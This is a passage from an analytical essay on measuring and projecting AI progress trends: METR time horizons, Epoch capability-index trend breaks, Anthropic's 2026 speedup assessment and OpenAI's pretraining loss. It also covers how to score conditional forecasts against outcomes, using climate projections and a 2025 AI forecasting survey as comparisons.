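Critics of the time horizon can point to thin data: only 5 of 31 tasks were timed, one model's score depends on four problems, and an early claim of acceleration was based on six points. The unit of measurement may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

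This could explain part of the faster growth around 2024. Horizons rose from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 in November 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, mostly across the range where difficulty barely changes. This can't explain the later growth, which was on tasks where difficulty does increase with length. Claude Opus 4.6 came out just under a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a horizon 12 times as long, a doubling about every 97 days. Even if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, the doubling time was about 144 days, well under seven months.

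The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler also supports the trend, since its changes to the human completion times moved horizons by up to 2.3x but the doubling time by less than 10%. One change was to include people's failed attempts, which METR ignores when it calculates a task's length. If half the experts who try a task give up or get it wrong, the task is probably harder than it looks from the successful attempts alone. Including the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's own adjustment for random errors in task length lowered them by about as much, so it isn't clear that the published horizons are too high.

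The doubling time depends less on the choice of tasks than individual models' scores do. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, horizons doubled 7.7 times in about 1,060 days, or once every 138 days. Using only METR's private tasks would cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, leaving 6.9 doublings, or one every 153 days. That cut, most of which comes from four RE-Bench problems, lengthens the doubling time by about 11%. The same cut would have a larger effect over a shorter period with fewer doublings and fewer models. METR's 89-day figure since 2024, which it gave without an uncertainty interval, therefore deserves less trust than its figure since 2023.

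ErnestScribbler found the doubling time robust to changes in the human completion times, but did not test changes to the tasks. Changing the tasks has caused the largest revision to the trend so far. TH1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, about twice as much as any variation in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data needed to do so. If METR did, the trend would change. Suppose ordinary experts would need twice as long as the people METR timed on the longest tasks, but the same time on short ones. The horizon of Opus 4.6 would then be twice as long and GPT-4's would stay the same, which adds one doubling and shortens the doubling time from 138 days to about 122. Guessed task lengths, which TH2 mostly relies on, could also bias the trend if METR's researchers consistently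 overestimate or underestimate long tasks.

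## Telling a changed trend from noise

A new set of tasks or a later starting year can shorten METR's doubling time without any change in how fast AI improves. A trend break is a lasting change in that pace, which makes the trend line steeper or flatter. Earlier projections assumed the old slope would continue, so after a break their errors grow every year. A one-off jump causes less error because it shifts the line without changing its slope. Models also scatter around any trend line, and that scatter is no reason to change a projection. For the first few months after an unusually strong model comes out, a break, a jump and ordinary scatter look much the same.

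### One line or two

The usual test compares a straight line with two lines that meet at a break date T:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

The last term is zero before T, so the slope is b before T and b + c after it. The analyst tries many values of T and keeps the one that gives the smallest total squared error.

The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because setting c to zero makes it straight. So the comparison needs a penalty for the two extra parameters, c and T. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 per parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Epoch also used for its compute trends, adds the natural logarithm of the number of data points per parameter, or about 2.8 for 17 points. Lower scores are better on both.

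Epoch AI tested for a change in trend by fitting a straight line and a bent line to record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whose scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 had set a record. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it. The bent line had an AIC of 43.6, against 48.8 for the straight line, and a BIC of 47.0, against 50.4 (lower is better on both). Epoch converts these gaps into odds of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 in favor of a break. When it resampled the data at random, the bent line fit better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC.

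These odds are decent but not overwhelming. The scores imply that adding the bend removed about 40% of the squared error, and that a single straight line would already have explained about 94% of the variation. The odds probably overstate the case for a bend a little, because the penalty counts the break date as one ordinary parameter even though Epoch picked the best of 5,000 candidates.

A break looks certain only later because a slope is hard to measure over a short period. If n records are spread evenly over the L years since a break, and they scatter around the line by σ points, the standard error of the new slope is roughly

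σ × √12 ÷ (L × √n)

Recent ECI records scatter by about 1.2 points, and 17 records in four years is about four a year.

| Time since the break | Records | Standard error of the new slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 2 | 6 points a year |
| 1 year | 4 | 2 points a year |
| 2 years | 8 | 0.7 points a year |

The change to detect in 2024 was about 7 points a year. The uncertainty would have been almost as large as the change after six months, and a tenth as large after two years. Epoch's data ran to 20 months after the estimated break. Analysts are also most likely to test for a break just after a new model has surprised them, when the last point on the chart is more likely than usual to be a lucky one.

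### The 2024 acceleration

The size and date of the 2024 break are much less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's 90% intervals range from 1.3x to 3.1x for the speedup and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch linked the break to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. But OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, after the end of the interval for the break date.

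A jump would explain the mismatch. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models and got slopes of 14 and 6 points a year, respectively. On the day the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace. The earlier fit required its two lines to meet, so it couldn't include a jump and probably bent months too early to reach the higher level. Epoch had already corrected how it joined the lines after receiving feedback, but this moved the break by only one day.

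Epoch's first analysis also left open whether progress had sped up gradually, since it compared only a bent line and a straight one. In April 2026, Epoch tried several curves, including a hyperbolic one, and judged each by how well it predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the measures cover many of the same models.

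The models released since Epoch first looked for a break are a better test of it than any penalty term. At that time, the record belonged to Gemini 3 Pro, which had set it in November 2025. Claude Fable 5 set a new record 203 days later. Over those 203 days, the record would have risen by 4.6 points at the slope from before the break, or by 8.6 points at the slope from after it. It rose by 9.4 points in Epoch's September data.

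For this trend, a publisher can give next year's figure as an ordinary conditional projection with a range. Epoch's line for reasoning models reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, and if the trend holds, a model that set a record that day would have a 90% chance of scoring between 166.2 and 176.4. The line for non-reasoning models would have reached only about 147 by then. The data show no sign of further acceleration up to the summer of 2026. By 1 September the trend line had reached about 165, but no model had beaten the 162.5 that Fable 5 scored in June.

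### Anthropic's pace in 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic examined a much more recent change at a single company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from mid-August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

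The main public evidence of acceleration comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Bot Mutiny also gives the range across METR's alternative analyses, 1.1x to 2.9x. The lower end of that range matters more than the interval, because at 1.1x growth has hardly accelerated. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

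Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best ECI score rose 12.9 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose 22.4 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's next flagship, Claude Opus 5, came out in late July and scored slightly below Fable 5. Extending the second period to that date adds six weeks without a new record and lowers the ratio to 1.5, which removes more than a quarter of the apparent acceleration.

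Part of the disagreement is over whether the trend became steeper or just jumped once. Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, was much stronger than Anthropic's earlier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. But Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out and raise the estimated speedup from about 1.7x to 1.9x. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the points well. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, which suggests that they are versions of the same underlying model. If so, the chart has fewer independent points than it appears to. dprkay leans towards a real acceleration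 but says the pattern may be noise because the error bars are so wide.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. With a speedup of 1.9x, AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. The AI Futures Project uses the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which moved its forecasts sharply earlier.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that continued through the debate over METR's report, proposes a duller explanation. The 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the one from reasoning models, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it did originally. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once. On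 this account Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI had, a year later.

This explanation fits the public scores well, but it only works if Anthropic introduced this kind of training early and scaled it up late. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch counts as a reasoning model, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That seems to count against a sudden expansion of reinforcement learning, although a better method could have had the same effect without more compute. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% estimate is for the present, so nostalgebraist could still be right about how the acceleration began.

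Outsiders can't investigate the question much further because of the redactions. The terms of the assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic said the removals protected information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and its conclusions about risk appeared in full. The missing evidence might not have settled the question, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. But some of it bears directly on the cause. dprkay quotes a passage from the report in which an Anthropic researcher's favored interpretation now reads "[redacted non-AI factor]".

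The redactions limit what readers can learn even about the size of the speedup. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. With an uncertainty range of 1.3x to 3x, no trend line can show whether Anthropic's speedup was above or below two.

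The competing explanations imply different slopes for 2027. The recent slope on METR's chart is about 29 AECI points a year, and dividing by 1.9 gives an old slope of about 15. If Anthropic only caught up on reinforcement learning, its scores should keep rising along the new straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is speeding up AI research, the line should get even steeper. If most of the change was a jump at Mythos, the slope should fall back towards 15. A publisher can reasonably state what each explanation implies, but the data don't justify picking one and putting a narrow interval around it. METR's twofold estimate should also be labeled as partly a judgment based on evidence readers can't see.

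### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but said the need for shared safety measures outweighed this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any reinforcement learning. For N tokens it is

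loss = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI measured all its models on the same held-out text from its own code, so this benchmark doesn't run out of hard questions the way others do.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to pretraining loss for METR. They left out an unreleased OpenAI model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability that a typical model gave to the right token grew about 2% a year in the early period and 17% a year in the later one. If the new line holds until late November, loss will have fallen more in nine months than in the nearly four years before.

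The break is much larger than in either of the other cases, and ordinary scatter is unlikely to explain it. But the figure of seven is sensitive to small changes in the old slope, because that slope was so close to zero. If loss had fallen by 0.03 a year before 2026 instead of 0.022, the same recent progress would be a fivefold acceleration. METR gives a range of about four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

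The old slope may also have been unusually flat. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated work all at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, when the trend bends, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw thinks a few larger training runs in quick succession would explain the rest, and says METR was mistaken to leave this explanation out.

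The criticism seems fair. A backlog is a simple explanation that fits public statements, and it leads to a very different projection. But Anthropic's data suggest that it isn't the full explanation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve. In an update to its November post, METR wrote that Anthropic's loss also appeared to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. METR thought the change was less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. A backlog at OpenAI can't explain a faster fall at Anthropic. The two companies measured loss on different text, so the size of the two changes can't be compared directly.

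A larger puzzle is that neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) had a break in early 2026, when the trend in loss did. On 5 December three METR researchers offered a possible reason in a short note, which METR described as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports. Their hypothesis, as Techkoll summarizes it, is that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. Benchmarks usually let a model write as much as it likes, so better use of output tokens can raise its scores while its loss barely changes.

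*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) shows how large this effect can be by comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's scores could therefore rise quickly in 2024 and 2025 while its loss was nearly flat. The hypothesis can explain 2026 as well only if OpenAI's gains from output tokens slowed at about the time its pretraining improved. That would be quite a coincidence, although moving staff and chips from one kind of training to the other might cause it. It is also possible that better prediction of OpenAI's code raises benchmark scores only a little, or only after a delay.

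Kaplan's main objection to loss is similar, that it leaves out reinforcement learning and so misses much of what makes models capable. He was responding to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree not to cross certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica reports that Anthropic is concerned such limits would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. If they did, loss might start to fall more slowly, but this would not show that AI progress had slowed.

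If the pace since February continues, extending OpenAI's new line gives a fall in loss of about 0.16 over the next year. If 2026 was mostly a backlog, the average pace since GPT-3.5 is a better guide, and it gives a fall of about 0.04. Neither figure can be used to project the models' capabilities, because the much faster fall in 2026 had no visible effect on the capability indices.

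## How to score a projection that holds only if a trend continues

If OpenAI still publishes its pretraining loss a year from now, we can check whether 0.16 or 0.04 was the better guess. A projection can miss by a month or by several years, either because the trend changed or because its author reasoned badly from the trend. The size of a miss is simple to measure, so most of the difficulty is in deciding how the score should treat the condition that the trend continues.

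### Measuring a miss

For a quantity that grows exponentially, the natural measure is the error in doublings:

error in doublings = log₂(observed ÷ projected)

If the projection was 4 hours and the outcome is 8, the error is +1, and if the outcome is 2 hours, it is −1. Percentages would make the first miss look twice as bad (100% against 50%), although both are off by a factor of two. Multiplying by the projected doubling time converts the error into time:

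months early = error in doublings × projected doubling time in months

The error in months is how much longer the projected line would have taken to reach the observed value, and a negative error means the outcome came later than projected. An error of one doubling equals seven months on a trend that doubles every seven months, but only 3.6 months on one that doubles every 3.6 months. Errors on fast trends therefore look smaller in months, so it makes sense to report errors in both months and doublings.

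Measuring a projection's error in doublings can be misleading for time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so a projection that missed by three doublings within that range might have misjudged AI progress very little.

If a publisher gives ranges, a scorer can check interval coverage:

coverage = intervals that contained the outcome ÷ all intervals

About nine in ten of a publisher's 90% intervals should contain the outcome, but the share varies widely in small samples. With ten such intervals, a perfectly calibrated publisher has a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer right. METR's switch from TH1 to TH1.1 provides a small test. METR listed old and new horizons side by side for seven models, and six of the new values fall inside the old 95% intervals. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below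 the old lower bound of 4.0. Six out of seven is 86%, which is below 95%, but seven independent and correctly sized intervals would include at least one miss 30% of the time. A scorer should also report the width of the intervals, since a range from one minute to one year would nearly always contain the outcome.

Yes-or-no claims with a probability attached, such as "a 90% chance by 2028", call for the Brier score:

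Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% claim scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The Brier score is "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect to score 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.25 by saying 90%. Nguyen and Fithian used proper scores to confirm METR's finding that a curve with one slope for all AI models predicts best. The single-slope curve beat METR's published method on 11 of 12 measures.

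Some quantities are much easier to project than others, so a scorer also needs a simple baseline for comparison:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of the baseline)

A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative score is worse than the baseline. The most common baseline is "no change", but almost any projection of growth in AI beats it. The long-run trend is a harder baseline to beat.

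### What to do with the "if"

When a projection misses and its condition also fails, a scorer can treat the published number as an unconditional forecast, count only projections whose conditions held, or rerun the original calculation with the actual inputs to see how much error remains.

Scoring the number as published needs no judgment about the condition and measures how far off a reader would have been by relying on that number. But it treats a publisher who called the assumptions unrealistic the same as one who expected them to hold.

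Counting only the cases where the condition held is useless for most AI trend projections, even though it sounds fairer. If the condition is that time horizons keep doubling every seven months, and they do, then the projected horizon has to be right, apart from noise. Every projection counted this way gets a near-perfect score. The score is informative only if the condition and the outcome are different things, as in "if training compute grows 5x a year, the ECI will reach 170".

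Rerunning the calculation splits the error in two:

log₂(observed ÷ published) = log₂(rerun ÷ published) + log₂(observed ÷ rerun)

The published value and the rerun differ only in their inputs, so the gap between them is the error from assuming the trend would continue. Any difference between the rerun and the outcome comes from the author's reasoning.

Climate scientists have used this approach on half a century of temperature projections. A warming projection depends on how fast "forcing" increases and how much the planet warms in response. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. As McKitrick (2020) explains, the response comes from the climate model, while the emissions behind the forcing come from socioeconomic projections outside it. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues argued in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model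 Projections* (2020) that climate modelers can't be expected to predict emissions, so a test of their physics should adjust for errors in forcing.

They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both temperature and carbon dioxide, and found 11 papers with 14 projections. They added one projection from each of the first three reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. They then compared each of the 17 with observations from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. One test used warming over time. The other used warming relative to forcing, which they expressed as the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would imply:

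implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, in watts per square meter. Hausfather and colleagues called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% interval for the difference between them included zero. Of the 17 projections, 10 were consistent on warming over time, and 14 were consistent after the adjustment for forcing.

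The best-known case is a 1988 study by James Hansen and colleagues, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. Its middle scenario, B, overestimated later warming by about 54%, but it also assumed that forcing would rise 27% faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an overestimate of about 21%, so by this rough split slightly more than half of the error came from the assumed forcing. The remaining error was within the uncertainty. Accounting for the difference in forcing raised Scenario B's skill, measured against a baseline of no warming, from 0.48 to 0.79.

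The adjustment didn't change the projections' average skill, which was 0.69 with or without it. Eight projections improved, eight got worse and one stayed the same. The largest fall was for a 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell, which scored 0.91 as published, the second-best of the 17, and 0.41 after the adjustment. Like several others of its time, it ignored the delay in warming that the oceans cause, which made its climate too sensitive. It also left out every influence other than carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too weak, and the two mistakes cancelled out. RealClimate (2019), a blog run by climate scientists, concluded from the study that models were getting things right for "mostly the right reasons".

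The method assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, which works badly when the scenario differs greatly from reality. In Hansen's Scenario C, forcing roughly stopped rising after 2000. The adjustment lowered that scenario's skill to 0.28, even though Scenario C came from the same climate model as Scenario B. Some of the increase from 10 to 14 consistent projections may also reflect wider error bars, since estimates of past forcing are uncertain too.

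A scorer can split the revision to Epoch's 2022 text projection in a similar way, because the projection had separate inputs. The condition was that datasets would grow 1.69x a year, and Epoch later measured growth at 2.4x. The size of the usable stock of text was part of the reasoning. If the scorer updates growth first, the date moves 1.3 years earlier, and the larger stock then moves it 3.9 years later. If the scorer updates the stock first, the date moves 6.8 years later, and the faster growth then moves it 4.2 years earlier. The larger stock accounts for the later date in both cases, but the size of its effect depends on the order. This splits a revision rather than an observed error, because nobody has yet seen the text run out.

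### Seven months or four: a worked example

Suppose that somebody had extended both the seven-month doubling time from Kwa and colleagues and a four-month one, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and has a horizon of 60 minutes on TH1.1. A year later, the two lines reach

60 minutes × 2^(12 ÷ 7) ≈ 197 minutes, or 3.3 hours

60 minutes × 2^(12 ÷ 4) = 480 minutes, or 8 hours

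Claude Opus 4.6 came out just under a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR's corrected estimate of its horizon is about 12 hours. The errors are

log₂(12 ÷ 3.3) ≈ 1.9 doublings, or 13 months early

log₂(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.6 doublings, or a little over 2 months early

A projection of no change from 60 minutes would have missed by 3.6 doublings. Against that baseline, the four-month projection has a skill of 0.84 and the seven-month projection has a skill of 0.48, the same as Hansen's Scenario B before adjustment. The seven-month projection was too low by a factor of almost four, which shows that a projection can miss by that much and still score fairly well against a weak baseline. With the seven-month projection as the baseline, the four-month projection has a skill of 0.69.

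"Thirteen months early" means that the seven-month line would have reached 12 hours only in March 2027, not that AI reached 3.3 hours 13 months ahead of schedule. In METR's January figures, GPT-5 had passed 3.3 hours by August 2025, about six months early. The March correction might put GPT-5 just below that level, in which case Claude Opus 4.5 passed it in November, three months early. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but a scorer who doesn't say which one they used can make the same miss look two to four times as large.

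The verdicts also depend on which estimate from METR counts as the outcome for Opus 4.6:

| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Error of the 7-month projection | Error of the 4-month projection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14.5 hours (February estimate) | +2.1 doublings (15 months early) | +0.9 doublings (3 months early) |
| 12 hours (corrected in March) | +1.9 (13 months early) | +0.6 (2 months early) |
| 7.6 hours (adjusted for noisy task lengths) | +1.2 (9 months early) | −0.1 (on time) |
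| 7.2 hours (private tasks only) | +1.1 (8 months early) | −0.2 (on time) |
| 5.3 hours (both adjustments) | +0.7 (5 months early) | −0.6 (2 months late) |

The table keeps the starting value at 60 minutes because METR found that neither adjustment changed the horizons of older models much. The seven-month projection is too slow in every row. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set with estimated lengths of more than eight hours, which also suggests that this projection was too slow. The four-month projection was too slow by METR's headline estimates and slightly too fast with both adjustments, so it is fairest to call it about right.

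The starting value is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes, and a trend that starts at 106 minutes and doubles every seven months reaches 5.8 hours, which is inside the interval for Opus 4.6. METR notes that results for different models are correlated, so comparing two models by their separate intervals somewhat overstates the uncertainty.

Scored as published, the seven-month projection missed by nearly two doublings. A scorer who counts only projections whose conditions held would discard it, because horizons doubled about every 3.3 months that year. Splitting the error between the growth rate and the reasoning assigns all of it to the growth rate. That split is uninformative here, because a straight line on a logarithmic chart contains no reasoning apart from its starting point and its rate. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's method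 doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons, so the exponential growth is purely an observed pattern. The extrapolation has no equivalent of the physics in a climate model. For an extrapolation like this one, only the score as published is informative, and it tests the choice of which past period to extend.

### How scores go wrong

In the worked example, the "observed" horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12 within eleven days, with no change in the model. Mixing vintages of the data can distort a score far more. The switch from TH1 to TH1.1 lowered the later GPT-4's horizon by 1.2 doublings. If a projection extended the old figure with a seven-month doubling time and was scored against a TH1.1 measurement, the change of tasks alone would shift the score by almost nine months. METR publishes the data for both versions and keeps a dated list of changes, so a scorer can take the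 start and the outcome from the same vintage. This will matter again for TH2. A scorer should use the first figure METR publishes for a bet on what METR will report, and the latest figure for a claim about what AI can do. If the two scores differ much, it seems best to give both.

Scorers can also count one success or failure many times. Someone who extends METR's seven-month line to 2026, 2027 and 2028, for both 50% and 80% horizons, has made six projections but essentially one bet. If n projections have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth only about

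n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Ten projections with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2. Hausfather and colleagues' 17 projections have this problem too, since five come from two papers by Hansen's group and all of them concern the same planet.

Outsiders can't observe some outcomes at all. They probably couldn't tell if a developer had run out of human-written text, and even inside access may not be enough. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR reports that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain about the evidence. A scorer should list projections about such outcomes as unresolved, because dropping them makes a track record look more complete than it is. Other outcomes are partly visible. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. This is enough to show that a projection of 8 hours was too low, but not that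 a projection of 30 hours was too high. METR also doesn't test every leading model, so its highest figure may understate the frontier.

Choosing which claims to score, and when, can bias the result, since critics may select the misses and publishers the hits. Hausfather and colleagues guarded against this with explicit rules for inclusion. They left the IPCC's 2007 report out of their main count because ten years of data were too few to draw much of a conclusion, but they still published its scores.

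Checking projections early creates a less obvious bias. A record can only rise, so an early check can show that a projection was too low but not that it was too high. Cotra could tell in March that forecasts for the end of 2026 had been too low, but anyone who forecast too high would have had to wait until the end of the year to find out. Early scorecards will therefore contain too many cases of AI exceeding expectations.

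### The case for leaving conditionals unscored

One could object that this scoring is unfair, because whoever assumed that the measured pace would last is responsible for an error of 1.9 doublings. Some projections are also warnings. A projection that text will soon run out gives developers a reason to find more of it or use it better, and if they prevent the shortage, the publisher gets a bad score even though the warning was useful. Publishers who worry about their scores may make their conditions vaguer or stop publishing dates.

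Hausfather and colleagues partly answer this by treating a scenario as a projection only if it was meant to be realistic and the actual climate forcing turned out broadly similar. The test of intent would exclude the web summary of Epoch's 2022 study because of its "unrealistic" assumptions, but it would still cover the date in the paper's abstract and METR's date for month-long tasks, which Kwa has endorsed.

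Projections are also worth scoring when their authors never believed them, because readers act on the published number and past misses are the best guide to how far off the next one might be. A record of how far straight lines have missed after one or two years accounts for the chance that the trend changes, which the usual confidence interval around a slope does not. A publisher could print the typical miss next to each new projection, and nobody would need to treat it as an admission of fault.

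Warnings that change behavior are harder to score, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. If developers respond by slowing the growth of their datasets, scorers can attribute that part of the error to the condition that the trend continues, and still judge the estimate of the data stock separately. They can't split the error of a pure trend line this way, but its publisher can state the probability that the trend will stay within a given range until a given date. Scorers can then calculate a Brier score for that probability whether the trend holds or breaks.

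## How forecasts built on these trends turned out

Forecasters came fairly close on AI benchmark scores for 2025, but they predicted only about half of what AI companies actually earned. Most forecasts of METR's time horizon for 2026 were too low. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project found that its scenario *AI 2027* was too fast, but by November it found the scenario too slow on one measure. Few of these records cover more than two years, and the same people appear in several of them.

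### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a project of the forecasting group Sage, asked eleven questions about where AI would stand a year later. 421 people responded, and Epoch AI analyzed the results. Five questions were about benchmarks related to AI research, four about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models, one about revenue and one about public concern. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

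| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
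| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecast beat a guess of no change on all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified, where it missed by 7 points and a guess of no change would have missed by 9. The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, probably in part because two errors cancelled out. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. The median was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

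Forecasters did worst on Cybench. Some had expected developers not to publicize high scores on a hacking test, and others had argued that the benchmark was hard but had not extrapolated its trend. Forecasts for OSWorld are hard to judge because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July.

Respondents could also give 80% ranges, and about 77% of these contained the outcome, which is very good calibration on its face. But only about a third of respondents gave a valid range, and the 906 ranges cover just seven outcomes, so one surprising result could have changed that percentage a lot.

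The median revenue forecast was too low by almost a doubling, partly because of how the survey was set up. It gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the combined figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied growth of 3.4x, which would have given almost $22 billion from the later starting point. Measured in doublings, the old starting figure explains about half of the miss. The other half is forecasting error, since revenue grew 4.8x rather than 3.4x. On public concern, a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate than the respondents' forecasts.

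The analysts had a stake in the result. Epoch wrote the analysis with AI Digest, which ran the survey, and the AI Futures Project, whose view of the future the questions were meant to track. Epoch also runs FrontierMath, and its own tests determined the answer to that question. Anyone can check the arithmetic against the published answers, so the stake matters mainly for how the analysts interpreted the results. Epoch suggested that AI might be "an even bigger deal than we thought" because even these optimists had underestimated revenue, but one question with an outdated starting figure is weak support for that conclusion.

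### What an ordinary score looks like

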